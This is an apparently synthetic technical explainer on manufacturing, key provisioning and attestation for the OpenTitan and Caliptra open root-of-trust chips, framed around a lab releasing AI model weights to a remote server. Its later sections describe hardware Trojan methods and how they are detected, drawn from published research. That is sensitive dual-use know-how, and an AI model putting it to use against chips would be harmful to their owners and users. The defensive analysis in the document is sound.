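# OpenTitan and Caliptra: manufacturing, key provisioning and endorsement of open root-of-trust chips

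## What an open root of trust is and what a relying party asks of it

A root of trust is the hardware and first code that a computer's other security checks rely on to behave correctly. It runs before anything else, checks the software that comes next, and can sign a report of what it found. Chip makers have mostly kept such designs private, but OpenTitan and Caliptra have published source, including the firmware and the register-transfer level (RTL) code from which engineers synthesize the chip's logic. Anyone may read, test or build from it.

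A laboratory that has trained a large AI model may want to run it on a server in somebody else's data center. It sends the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key. It will release the key only if the server's root of trust attests to the expected state by returning a signed report of which chip it is and which code and settings it started with. The laboratory is the relying party because it acts on the chip's signed statement, in this case by releasing a key that it can't take back if the server turns out to be an impostor.

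This arrangement is standard. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's account of how attestation works, lists protecting a machine learning model among its reference uses. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes early research on a key server of this kind, with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standardized security chip, as the root of trust. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model stays encrypted until the hardware and software pass attestation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the risks that remain after that: vulnerable code inside the approved software, a compromised administrator of the key service, side channels and physical attack. An attestation report can show what software started and on which chip, but the laboratory may be right to accept the report and still lose its weights in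 one of these ways.

### Signatures, fuses and the first code

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder signs with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly those bytes, but it does not identify the signer. That requires a certificate, in which an authority signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. A higher authority may certify that authority's key in turn, forming a chain that must end at a key the relying party decided in advance to trust, called a trust anchor. For the laboratory, the trust anchor will usually be a key of the chip's maker.

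Authorities normally keep their signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a protected device that uses the keys without revealing them. An HSM makes a key hard to copy, but it does much less to stop an operator with legitimate access from requesting a signature on the wrong thing.

The chip needs memory that later software cannot alter. Read-only memory (ROM) holds the first code the chip runs, and the factory fixes its contents when it makes the chip. One-time programmable (OTP) fuses store bits that can each be set once and never cleared. They hold values that differ between chips or that the maker decides late, such as secrets, public keys and the record of whether test access is open.

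*Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes secure boot from measured boot, both of which happen as a machine starts. In secure boot, the ROM uses a public key from ROM or fuses to verify a signature over the next stage of firmware, and each stage then verifies its successor. In measured boot, each stage also computes a hash of the next one before running it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes.

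Secure boot alone would not satisfy the laboratory. It accepts any software signed with the right keys, and the holders of those keys may have signed an old version with a known vulnerability or a build with a debugging console. Measurements let the laboratory check the software against its own list of what is acceptable.

In attestation, the root of trust signs the measurements together with a fresh random number from the laboratory and sends them there. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. Birkholz and colleagues call the server the Attester. A Verifier appraises its evidence against known-good reference values, and a Relying Party acts on the result. Here the laboratory does both jobs. An Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the Attester's ability to produce truthful evidence. Birkholz and colleagues define a root of trust as a component that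 somebody has to vouch for because nothing generates evidence about it.

### Deriving keys from a secret and a measurement

Both projects build their attestation on DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a scheme from the industry's Trusted Computing Group. Its starting point is the unique device secret (UDS), a random value that differs for every chip. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a detailed version of the scheme from an open project for embedded software, mixes the UDS with a description of the first program to obtain a compound device identifier (CDI), which is also secret. Leaving out formatting details, the calculation is:

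```
CDI(1)   = KDF( UDS,    H(code, configuration, authority, mode, hidden) )
CDI(n+1) = KDF( CDI(n), H(the same five inputs for the next program) )
```

H is a hash. KDF is a key derivation function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs, and nobody can recover the secret from that output. Of the five inputs, "code" is the hash of the program about to run. "Configuration" covers settings that matter to security, and "authority" represents the public keys that secure boot accepts. "Mode" is a single byte that shows whether the chip is in normal operation, debugging, recovery or an unconfigured state. "Hidden" is an optional value that appears in no certificate, for example a secret that changes when the chip gets a new owner.

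The order of operations also matters. The ROM measures the first program and computes its CDI. It derives a key pair from the UDS and then locks the UDS so that no later software can read it. It derives a second key pair from the CDI and uses the UDS-derived private key to sign a certificate that records the new public key and the measurements. It destroys the UDS-derived private key and only then passes control to the program, along with the CDI and the certificate. That program can repeat the procedure for its successor, using its CDI in place of the UDS, and the certificates form a chain.

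Suppose an attacker replaces the server's boot loader with one that will copy out the decrypted weights, and the replacement gets past secure boot. The ROM hashes the altered loader, so the loader receives a different CDI and different keys, and its certificate records the new hash. The loader cannot forge a certificate with the old hash, because the ROM locked the UDS before the loader ran. The laboratory sees that the measurement is not on its list and does not release its key.

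All of this depends on the key pair derived from the UDS. Any computer can generate a public key, so an outside authority has to certify the chip's public key during manufacture. This certificate is the endorsement, and the key it covers is the chip's first identity, called the Creator Identity in OpenTitan and the initial device identity (IDevID) in Caliptra. Someone who copied the UDS at the factory could compute the same keys on an ordinary computer and sign any measurements they liked, at least if the derivation uses no other secret. CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, describes such an attacker, who holds the UDS and can use the IDevID as if it were their own.

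### Three designs from two projects

OpenTitan is a family of designs. Earl Grey is a separate chip with its own processor, memory and peripherals, and a maker can use it to implement the full TPM specification, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan*. Darjeeling is a block for building into a larger chip. The project's catalog lists Earl Grey as in production. OpenTitan notes that the chip company Rivos has used Darjeeling in production devices but that it "requires further design verification". The family also includes Earl Grey 2 and Peppermint, a small block for products such as wearables.

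Caliptra is always a block inside a data-center chip, such as a processor, graphics chip or storage controller. The chip vendor is the company that builds it in. Caliptra's scope is deliberately narrow. In what its developers call passive mode, the host chip measures its own firmware and sends the results to Caliptra, which stores them and signs reports about them. A newer "subsystem" form also manages the host chip's secure startup. At Hot Chips 2023, Caliptra's presenters compared it to a door that records who enters a room, regardless of the décor. One risk for the laboratory is that a host chip could send Caliptra manipulated measurements, which CHIPS Alliance lists as a threat.

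Whether a separate chip or a block inside the processor is better depends on which attacks are the main concern. Someone with access to the server can tamper with the wiring between a separate chip and the parts it monitors. CHIPS Alliance argues that a reasonably skilled physical attacker can bypass such a chip, and that the block is much harder to bypass. But the block shares its silicon and its factory with a large amount of the vendor's own logic. The laboratory's server might well contain both, such as an Earl Grey chip on the motherboard and a Caliptra block in each accelerator.

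Google started OpenTitan with lowRISC and other partners in 2018 and announced it in November 2019, according to OpenTitan's project history. lowRISC is a not-for-profit company that Gardner (2024) describes as a spin-out of Cambridge University's computer science department. lowRISC maintains the design, runs the governing board, technical committee and working groups, and manages the legal framework. The chip maker Nuvoton began fabricating production chips in February 2025, and the first Chromebooks with them were on sale by March 2026.

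AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed Caliptra and opened it in October 2022. The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-center hardware, hosts the specification. CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, announced that December that it was the new host for the RTL, verification suite and firmware (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Anyone may contribute to Caliptra or build it into a chip, but the four founders make up the technical committee, which decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote and controls the trademark, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). If each company has one vote, any three can overrule the fourth.

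OpenTitan and Caliptra are not fully independent projects. Google has a leading part in both, and its *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) mentions that developers are adapting OpenTitan's components for Caliptra. lowRISC has also worked with Google and Microsoft on the tests for Caliptra 2.2, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026). A relying party that requires reports from both an OpenTitan chip and a Caliptra block gets some protection against a flaw in either, but probably less than two unrelated designs would give.

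### Who makes, owns and uses an OpenTitan chip

OpenTitan's security model assigns responsibilities to roles but does not specify which companies fill them. The Silicon Creator makes, packages and tests the chip and gives it its first identity. The Silicon Owner holds the keys that decide which main software the chip runs, and gives the chip an additional identity. An Application Provider supplies programs that run on top of the owner's software. The End User uses the product and has no influence on the chip's identities.

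In OpenTitan, owning a stage of software means controlling the key that signs it. The Silicon Creator is responsible for the ROM and the ROM_EXT, the updatable code that runs immediately after the ROM. The Silicon Owner controls the boot loaders and the kernel, and the Application Provider controls whatever runs above them. Buying a chip or having it on one's premises does not by itself make someone its Silicon Owner.

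Several companies can share a single role. The Silicon Creator may consist of a design house that prepares the layout, a foundry that makes and probes the wafers, an outside company (an OSAT) that packages the chips and runs their final tests, and another that manages identity provisioning. A certificate in the Silicon Creator's name then depends on the conduct of all four, although the laboratory may know of only one.

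One company sometimes fills several roles. In OpenTitan's example of a chip sold as a TPM, the same company makes the chip and controls its software, buyers can change neither, and there is one identity instead of two. With a SIM card, the provisioner may become involved at the end of manufacturing and then also act as owner. In a laptop's embedded controller, the Silicon Owner may write the only application. Combining roles simplifies the software but removes a check, because there is no separate owner to inspect what the creator delivered.

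In Caliptra, by contrast, the chip vendor arranges manufacture, issues the IDevID certificate and signs the firmware, which an owner also signs. The laboratory does not need to hold any of these roles in either scheme. If it rents the server, the data-center operator may be the Silicon Owner, and the laboratory is an outside party that receives a signed message.

### From the published design to a verified report

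The laboratory cannot see most of the steps between the source code on a public website and the report on its screen.

| Step | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Published design | Developers release a version of the RTL and ROM code | Project members and contributors |
| Masks | Engineers turn that version into a physical layout, and a mask maker turns the layout into the stencils for production | Design house or chip vendor, mask maker |
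| Wafers | The factory builds the circuits in silicon | Foundry |
| Test | Technicians probe the wafers, then package the chips and test them again | Foundry, OSAT |
| Identity | Each chip receives its secrets, and an authority endorses its first public key | Provisioning company or chip vendor |
| Code-signing keys | The parties settle whose signatures the chip will accept on its software | Silicon Creator and Silicon Owner; in Caliptra, chip vendor and owner |
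| Delivery | Chips travel to board makers, server builders and the data center | Carriers, assemblers, operator |
| Verification | Someone checks the report, the certificates and the measurements | Relying party, or a verifier it trusts |

People who call such a chip trustworthy because it is open may mean that the design is sound, that this particular chip follows the design, or that this key belongs to such a chip. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and openness supports some of them much more than others.

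Openness helps most with the soundness of the design, because outsiders can read the logic, simulate it and attack it. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports tests of OpenTitan silicon, carried out with the design teams, that led to several hardening measures. MacDonald and colleagues ran AI agents over the code of Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related firmware project, and maintainers then confirmed dozens of previously unknown security-relevant bugs. That result seems to be both a success for openness and a reason for caution. Publication let the researchers find the bugs, but the bugs had been in public view until somebody looked hard enough, and a flaw in the ROM or the RTL stays in every chip already made.

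Published RTL gives buyers a design to compare a chip against, which buyers of closed chips lack, but checking that a given chip follows the design requires physical work on the silicon. The published design also leaves out parts of the chip, as lowRISC acknowledges that makers must add proprietary analog circuits and memories. A foundry or design house could secretly alter the chip without changing the public repository. The altered chip could still pass through the factory, receive a genuine endorsement, and report the expected measurements.

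The source code offers hardly any evidence that a key belongs to such a chip. Even with a flawless design and a faithful factory, one dishonest employee could get the provisioning authority to certify a key pair generated on a laptop. The laptop could then sign a report with all the right measurements, and the laboratory would send it the key to the weights. Published provisioning procedures are no evidence that anyone followed them on a given day. CHIPS Alliance calls operational security during manufacture critical, but places it outside the scope of the Caliptra specification and leaves it to each chip vendor.

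Yet the laboratory has to rely on this last claim first. It is far away and receives only bytes. What reviewers have established about the design, and what inspectors may have established about a batch of chips, applies to this server only if the endorsed key is actually inside one of those chips.

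## Finding out which parts of the chip are published

The value of a design review to the laboratory depends on how much of the chip the reviewers could read. Both projects publish their digital logic but leave out other parts, and vendors rarely advertise which parts are published. Anyone can find out by making an inventory from the public repositories and documents, then asking the vendor a few questions.

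### Fixing the version and listing the parts

The inventory has to start from the exact release used to build the chip. OpenTitan's main development branch now contains Earl Grey 2, and OpenTitan directs readers to a separate branch, earlgrey_1.0.0, for the first production silicon. Earl Grey 2 keeps its permanent data in resistive RAM, which replaces both flash and fuses, and it has 192 KiB of ROM, compared with 32 KiB in the production chip.

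Documents also go out of date. OpenTitan's chip specification for Earl Grey describes one serial port and emulated flash memory, while the datasheet for the production release lists four serial ports and a megabyte of real flash. Where documents disagree, the release's RTL is authoritative. The vendor should confirm which revision it sent to the factory, because the version Google announced as frozen in June 2023 was for engineering samples.

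The next step is to go through the parts in roughly the order of manufacture and mark each as public, private or unknown. If only a simulation model or a digital wrapper is public, only the part's interface counts as published. For example, the public source for Earl Grey includes a model of the chip's oscillator, which lets a simulator run but does not show how to build one.

| Part of Earl Grey | Mark | What an outsider can read |
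|---|---|---|
| Digital logic | Public | The RTL, without the production values of some constants |
| Verification tests | Public | Testbenches, test plans and results |
| ROM code | Source public, production image unknown | The source code |
| Analog sensor top | Private | A specification, a list of signals and a simulation model |
| Noise source | Private | The digital wrapper that tests its output |
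| Flash, fuse, ROM and SRAM arrays | Private | The controllers around them |
| Pads | Wiring public, circuits probably private | Which type of pad serves which pin |
| Production synthesis | Unknown | A top-level design intended for synthesis |
| Layout and masks | Private | Nothing |
| Vendor's own software | Private | Reference firmware from the project |

The layout is private almost by necessity. It contains the foundry's memory cells, so nobody could publish the whole of it without disclosing them.

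### What the closed circuits do

lowRISC describes the missing parts as property of chip vendors and foundries. Part of the reason is technical. RTL can move from one factory to another, but a flash cell or a noise source works only in the manufacturing process for which somebody designed it, so the project has no universal version to publish. There are also commercial reasons. Foundries guard their memory cells because the layout reveals details of the process, and analog circuits are one of the few things that distinguish a vendor's chip from a competitor's when both use the same free logic. A vendor may also prefer that attackers not know the voltage at which a sensor trips.

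The analog sensor top is probably the most important closed part. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes a block that converts the external supply into the chip's internal voltages, generates its four clocks, releases it from reset, produces raw random bits and monitors for physical attacks. An attacker with physical access to the server may briefly disturb the voltage or clock to try to make the processor skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature. The block's sensors are meant to detect these disturbances. They send alarms to the published logic over pairs of wires with opposite values, so that an attacker can't suppress an alarm by forcing one wire high or low.

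That encoding protects only the wires. A sensor that is too insensitive, or that the vendor left switched off, still sends a valid "no alarm" signal, and nobody could discover this from the RTL. According to OpenTitan, Nuvoton controls most of the countermeasures through configuration registers, and on a production chip the ROM must copy the settings for these registers from fuses at startup. Under the specification, fuses also determine how the ROM responds to each alarm, from ignoring it to halting immediately. Two chips with identical logic and ROM could therefore respond differently to the same attack. The inventory needs a separate line for these fuse settings, marked unknown until the vendor discloses them.

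The noise source feeds the random number generator. Earl Grey uses random numbers to create secrets and to disguise its computations, so anyone who can predict the noise may be able to guess the keys generated from it. The published wrapper runs statistical health checks on the incoming bits. These checks catch a broken source, such as one stuck at zero, but not one deliberately built to be predictable. Such a source could emit the output of a good cipher, which looks random to any statistical test even though whoever holds the cipher's key can predict every bit.

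Flash holds the updatable software. A malicious flash array could return the genuine code while the ROM checks it and different code afterwards, which would defeat both secure boot and the measurements the laboratory relies on. The published flash controller can scramble the contents, which makes this attack much harder if the array's designer doesn't know the scrambling keys.

The fuse array holds the chip's secrets and its life-cycle state. If an attacker can make some bits read incorrectly, the chip may start with its test access open. An attacker who can see the bits under a microscope may also be able to copy the secrets, although the published controller scrambles them.

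Faults in the power circuits are less likely to expose the laboratory's weights directly. When the supply fails, the sensor top and the flash together handle the shutdown, and a mistake there could damage the memory cells during a write. This would mostly affect availability. But the regulators also affect how much of the chip's activity shows in its power consumption, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use that to work out keys.

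When Nuvoton began production, Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) described the chip as Google's first broadly used root of trust "with a fully transparent design and origin". The inventory contradicts this if "transparent" means open to the public. The same announcement lists what the partners provide: RTL, verification code, integration guidelines and reference firmware. None of these covers the sensor top or the layout.

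The phrase is easier to defend as a description of Google's own position. Google contrasts the chip with parts it bought earlier, for which it could see little or none of the source, and lowRISC gives OpenTitan members documents and other deliverables that the public doesn't get. Google may well have seen much more than the laboratory can. lowRISC also notes that the chips aren't sold on the open market, so the laboratory would have to remove them from finished products such as Chromebooks before opening them.

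### Constants missing from the public source

Even the digital logic is not fully public. Earl Grey's netlist, the list of gates and wires that synthesis produces from the RTL, contains random constants that the Silicon Creator should choose privately. Schaffner's *Add support for generating random netlist constants*, the change that introduced the mechanism, derives them from a single seed. The public file contains a seed with a notice to replace it before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory.

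OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists several constants in the fuse controller, including the keys that scramble the secret areas of the fuses and the token that takes a chip out of the raw state in which it comes off the production line. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* also describes the encoding of the life-cycle state as "a netlist secret". Even software on the chip can't read this encoding in raw form.

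Unlike the UDS, these values are the same in every chip of a production run. Whoever prepares the netlist has them, and the foundry receives them as part of the layout. An attacker could also try to recover them by taking one chip apart under a microscope. This should work for the scrambling keys, because the circuits need them in usable form. The attacker could then use those keys on fuse contents read from any other chip in the run. The unlock token is better protected because the logic compares hashes, according to Schaffner's *Statically precompute hashed tokens from netlist constants*, so an attacker who images the chip should find only the token's hash. Anyone who kept a copy of the token when the vendor generated it can still use it.

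CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification requires designers to treat any key embedded in the RTL as having low value, falling to zero within "a number of quarters", because an attacker in the supply chain can destroy one chip to extract the key and nobody will notice one missing part. The same reasoning seems to apply to OpenTitan's scrambling keys.

The private constants also make independent checks harder. If the laboratory's engineers synthesize the public source, their netlist will differ from the production one for legitimate reasons. The differences will extend beyond the constants themselves, because synthesis tools simplify the gates around each one. But if Nuvoton forgot to replace the public seed, anyone reading the source could compute all the values that depend on it. The laboratory should ask Nuvoton to confirm that it replaced the seed.

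### Rebuilding the ROM image

The ROM looks like the best candidate for an independent check, because its source is public and comparing hashes gives a definite answer. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification*, all the code is in a single directory except some basic utilities, the memory layout and automatically generated register definitions. When Earl Grey starts, its hardware hashes the ROM's contents and uses the result in deriving the chip's keys. An outsider would compile the ROM from earlgrey_1.0.0, hash it the same way and compare the result with the hash from a production chip.

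Outsiders should not need the vendor's public code-signing keys to reproduce the ROM image, because OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* places those keys in fuses rather than in the image. The ROM must check a SHA-256 hash over all the key slots before it uses any of them.

The compiler is a more serious obstacle, because different versions or settings often produce different bytes from the same source. The outsider therefore needs the vendor's exact tools and settings. Scrambling may be another obstacle. The chip stores its ROM in scrambled form, and since the contents are the same in every chip, the scrambling key has to be a netlist constant as well. If the hardware hashes the scrambled words, nobody can reproduce the hash without that constant.

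No outsider seems to have reported a match with a production chip, and Google's announcements of the design freeze and of production don't include a reference hash. The production image therefore stays marked unknown. Nuvoton could change that by publishing the tool versions, the expected hash and, if necessary, the scrambling constant. Even then, altered masks could make the chip return the expected hash, because the chip calculates the hash of its own ROM.

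### What the verification figures measure

Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) reports functional and code coverage above 90%, both for individual blocks and for Earl Grey as a whole, and more than 40,000 tests every night. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's RTL freeze* reports that coverage "typically" exceeds 90%, a slightly weaker claim. The project's website now gives 40,000 test runs per nightly regression, with several regressions a week. These regressions usually repeat a test many times with different random inputs, so the number of distinct tests is probably much smaller.

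Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests exercise, counted in lines, branches and similar units. For functional coverage, engineers list situations in advance, such as a reset during a fuse write, and measure the share that the tests reach. Low figures would be a clear warning that large parts of the design had never run in simulation.

High coverage figures are harder to interpret. Suppose a block should let software read only addresses 0 to 99 out of 256, but a design mistake makes the address comparison ignore the highest bit. One test reads address 50 and succeeds, and another tries address 120 and is refused, both correctly. These tests exercise every line and both outcomes, so code coverage is 100%. But the faulty comparison treats address 150 as address 22, so the block would let software read it. Functional coverage would help only if somebody had put that situation on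 the list.

MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to find bugs in OpenTitan and other projects, which is evidence that this worry is not just theoretical. Coverage also describes only the RTL in simulation, where models replace the flash and the noise source, and not the closed circuits, the fuse settings or the manufactured chip. The penetration-testing framework described in OpenTitan's *Security* is more relevant to physical attacks, because engineers use it to run side-channel and fault-injection attacks on real chips and on FPGAs, the reprogrammable chips on which they try out the design.

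### The same inventory for Caliptra

For Caliptra, the laboratory needs the version numbers of the RTL, ROM and firmware, because CHIPS Alliance numbers them separately and allows some combinations of versions. For example, a chip with version 1.0 RTL and ROM can run version 1.2 firmware. In the 2.0 series, vendors should use only RTL version 2.0.2 or later, because earlier releases don't meet the ROM's compatibility requirements.

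The RTL, ROM source and firmware are public, and outsiders have examined them. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, reviewed the ROM and firmware to find out, among other things, whether an attacker could bypass the firmware checks or remove measurements undetected.

The private share of a chip with Caliptra is much larger than in Earl Grey, because Caliptra is only one block within a host chip. CHIPS Alliance puts Caliptra's size at about a quarter of a square millimeter, which would be 0.05% of the area of a 500-square-millimeter accelerator. The specification also excludes foundry components, analog circuits, physical countermeasures, and the tests and initialization after manufacture, all of which the chip vendor supplies.

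The vendor's memories hold Caliptra's ROM and working data, and the vendor's fuses hold the seed for the UDS. CHIPS Alliance requires that no updatable code on the host chip be able to read the fuses holding Caliptra's secrets. It also wants enough physical protection that an attacker must ruin the chip to read the UDS fuses. An outsider can read these requirements but can't see how a particular vendor met them. In passive mode, the digital fuse controller is also the vendor's own. The subsystem form adds published fuse and life-cycle controllers.

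A vendor in passive mode may also feed Caliptra random numbers from its own generator. CHIPS Alliance discourages this in production chips because it offers less assurance, and the subsystem form requires Caliptra's internal generator. The digital part of that generator is inside Caliptra and public, but the vendor provides the physical noise source it needs.

The vendor also supplies the obfuscation key. Fuses store the UDS seed in encrypted form, and Caliptra's hardware uses this key to decrypt it at each cold start. In Design & Reuse's *From Specification to Silicon*, the memory company eMemory warns about vendors that build the key into the chip's metal layers. Every chip in the product line then has the same key, so an attacker who reverse-engineers one chip has the key for all of them. eMemory sells an alternative, so it has an interest in making this sound alarming. To recover a chip's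 UDS, the attacker also needs that chip's encrypted seed. But someone at the factory who programmed the fuses may have kept a list of seeds, and with the key could compute the identity of every chip on it.

### What the names guarantee

Both projects use the Apache license, which lets a vendor change either design and sell the result without publishing the changes. The projects control vendors mainly through the trademark.

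OpenTitan reserves its name for members whose implementations meet certain conditions. To be certified, a chip must satisfy a technical framework that the project's governing board approves, and lowRISC's board of directors must then approve the chip. For now the project agrees on and checks the conditions case by case, so the laboratory can't look up what a particular chip had to satisfy. Anyone else may build the design and describe the product as based on OpenTitan if they make clear that the project has not certified it.

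Caliptra's rule for the subsystem form is more specific. According to CHIPS Alliance, a vendor that wants to use the name must take the Caliptra core, the life-cycle and fuse controllers and several other listed blocks "as is without change". Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* says that a manufacturer must complete a trademark audit before claiming to use Caliptra, and that many combine it with an independent security review under an Open Compute Project program. The laboratory can therefore ask the vendor for a record of the audit. However, the four founding companies that control the trademark also build Caliptra into their own chips.

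The rule lets the vendor add clock generators, firewalls, address translation and sensors around the block, and decide which debugging access on the host chip corresponds to each of Caliptra's debug levels. A compliant chip could therefore contain an unmodified Caliptra block and still have a debug policy that exposes the laboratory's weights elsewhere on the chip, so the request to the vendor should cover that policy as well as the audit report.

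## Fabricating the chip and checking that the silicon matches the design

A vendor could answer every question in the inventory truthfully and still ship a chip that differs from its design, because the design passes through several companies between the final RTL and the finished part. Any of them could change it by accident or on purpose, so the laboratory needs to know who these companies are and whether anyone would notice a change.

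### From frozen RTL to production

Google and Nuvoton have worked together on a stand-alone OpenTitan chip since at least December 2020, when Google's *OpenTitan at one year* (2020) announced the collaboration. On June 15, 2023, the project froze the RTL for the engineering samples and released it for synthesis, layout and fabrication. Google planned a small batch first, so that engineers could test the silicon before anyone ordered large volumes. It expected those samples by the end of the year.

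Public accounts disagree about when Earl Grey's layout went to the factory, a step called tapeout. OpenTitan dates it to November 2023, while Electronic Design's *Open for Business* (2024) dates it to mid-2023. The earlier date seems more likely, because OpenTitan also lists validated chips in February 2024, and three months is very little time to make, package and test a new chip.

In May 2024, Nuvoton (2024) announced that ChromeOS planned to use the chip. It offered samples through an early-access program and promised volume production by 2025. Production began in February 2025. Google already had production chips available for laboratory testing and expected larger volumes from the spring. CNX Software's *Nuvoton introduces the first security chip based on OpenTitan* (2025) noted that the part still had no proper name. By July 2026, Earl Grey was in mass production, according to lowRISC's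 *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026). Nuvoton said in 2024 that it would sell the chip on the open market as well as to Google, but outsiders still can't simply order one.

None of these announcements names the foundry, the manufacturing process, the mask maker or the companies that package and test the chips. In its 2025 announcement, Google promised a transparent "origin" but identified only Nuvoton. Nuvoton says it owns factories for 6-inch wafers but doesn't say they make this chip. They probably don't, because 6-inch factories mostly run processes much older than one would expect for a chip with a megabyte of flash and a 100 MHz processor (the speed given in All About Circuits' *OpenTitan Partners Release First Open-Source Chip to Commercial Market*). lowRISC has announced that Earl Grey 2 will use a different process but named neither process.

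The laboratory should ask Nuvoton for these names, especially the process, because transistor size strongly affects how well an inspector can check the chip.

### Where a change could enter

A design house places and wires the netlist's gates to produce a layout. The layout consists mostly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as logic gates that the foundry supplies as a library. Proprietary blocks also go in at this stage. Dominic Rizzo, one of OpenTitan's founders, told Electronic Design that the group worked with chip companies in the final stages of development to fill gaps with closed circuits.

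*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how little access an attacker might need after that. The attacker could intercept the layout file on its way to the foundry, break into the portal that receives it, or have an ordinary foundry job with access to intermediate files. Normal production would then put the altered cells into every chip without further help from the attacker.

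| Point of entry | Who could make the change | Chips affected | Would comparison with the final layout reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, before handover | Design house, supplier of a closed block | Whole run | No, the layout already contains the change |
| Layout file, after handover | Interceptor, foundry employee | Whole run | Yes, if the inspector has the design house's own copy |
| Masks | Mask maker, foundry | Every chip from those masks | Yes, if the change alters visible shapes |
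| Wafer processing | Foundry engineers | Anything from one wafer to the whole run | Often not |
| Finished chips | Packager, test house, carrier, board assembler | As few as one | Only if somebody inspects that particular chip |

Substitution of finished chips happens in ordinary commerce. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) describes dissolving the packages of microSD cards labeled with the same brand and capacity. The chips inside varied widely, and he suspected that some came from unauthorized production runs.

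A substitute for an OpenTitan chip also needs an endorsed key, so an attacker would have to get the substitute endorsed or copy a genuine chip's secrets. A chip altered through the layout or the masks is more dangerous in this respect because it receives its certificate along with all the others.

### Kinds of hardware Trojan

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. The most direct method is to add gates. Designers fill the gaps in every layout with cells that compute nothing, and an attacker can replace some of these filler cells with working logic. The added logic might open the debug port when a particular 64-bit value appears. A tester who tried a billion random values a second would need about 585 years, on average, to trigger it.

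Packing the layout more tightly leaves less room for such logic, but probably doesn't rule it out. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to harden layouts for a 7-nanometer process against three attackers. Even the highly optimized layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

An attacker can also replace one standard cell with another. Dorschel and colleagues did this in complete layouts of Ibex, the open processor core that Earl Grey uses. They replaced three gates with their logical opposites in a 65-nanometer version and two in a 28-nanometer version. In both versions, the change made the privilege-checking circuit always grant access, so any program could read protected memory. They tested the altered layouts in simulation but did not manufacture them.

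The Trojan has no trigger, so the first test of a forbidden access would expose it. Earl Grey also runs a second copy of the processor in step with the first and raises an alarm if their outputs differ, so an attacker would have to alter both copies or disable the comparison. An attack on Earl Grey would therefore take more than two or three gates, but the number might still be small.

Some Trojans leave every visible shape on the chip unchanged. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes Trojans made by altering only the doping, the impurities that determine how each region of silicon conducts. This can leave a transistor permanently on or off. In a random number generator based on Intel's, the method fixed most of the internal state and left only a chosen number of bits, such as 32, unpredictable. The output still passed Intel's self-test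 and a standard suite of statistical tests. With 32 unpredictable bits, an attacker who knew the fixed ones could recover a key drawn from the generator by trying about four billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

*A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016) describes a hardware Trojan with an analog trigger. A small capacitor gains a little charge each time a chosen wire switches, and the charge leaks away between switches. Normal programs rarely switch the wire often enough for the charge to build up. The attacker's program switches it rapidly until the voltage crosses a threshold, and the circuit then overwrites the bit that records the processor's privilege level. Yang, Hicks and colleagues manufactured a processor with this Trojan and showed that the attack worked. Because the capacitor replaces a digital counter, the Trojan needs very few parts, and a search for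 suspicious counting logic would miss it.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) reports the best public measurements of detection. One team introduced ten differences between the silicon and the layout file for each of four real chips from successive process generations. A second team had to find them without knowing where they were. This team ground away the package, etched off the silicon from the back and photographed the lowest layer under a scanning electron microscope. Software then divided the image into cells and compared each one with the type named in the layout.

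Puschner and colleagues' results table lists four additional cells and six exchanged cells among the ten differences on each chip.

| Process | Cells | Area examined | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

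The software found 37 of 40 changes among about 3.4 million cells. The three it missed were all exchanged cells on the 28-nanometer chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms, which a person can check by hand.

The team that made the changes had placed them at random, but a real attacker would choose which cells to change. Dorschel and colleagues returned to the same images to find out which ones. They located each cell's vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise. They then compared all pairs of cell types with the same width but different functions. They detected all 40 original changes, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed.

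But they also found pairs of cells that can't be told apart by comparing via patterns. Five pairs in the 28-nanometer library had identical patterns, as did one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometer libraries. In the 65-nanometer library the closest pair scored 0.97, where 1 means identical. Most of these pairs were logical opposites, such as a gate that outputs 1 when its inputs differ and one that outputs 1 when they match. Sharper images of the same kind wouldn't help, because the vias are in the same places.

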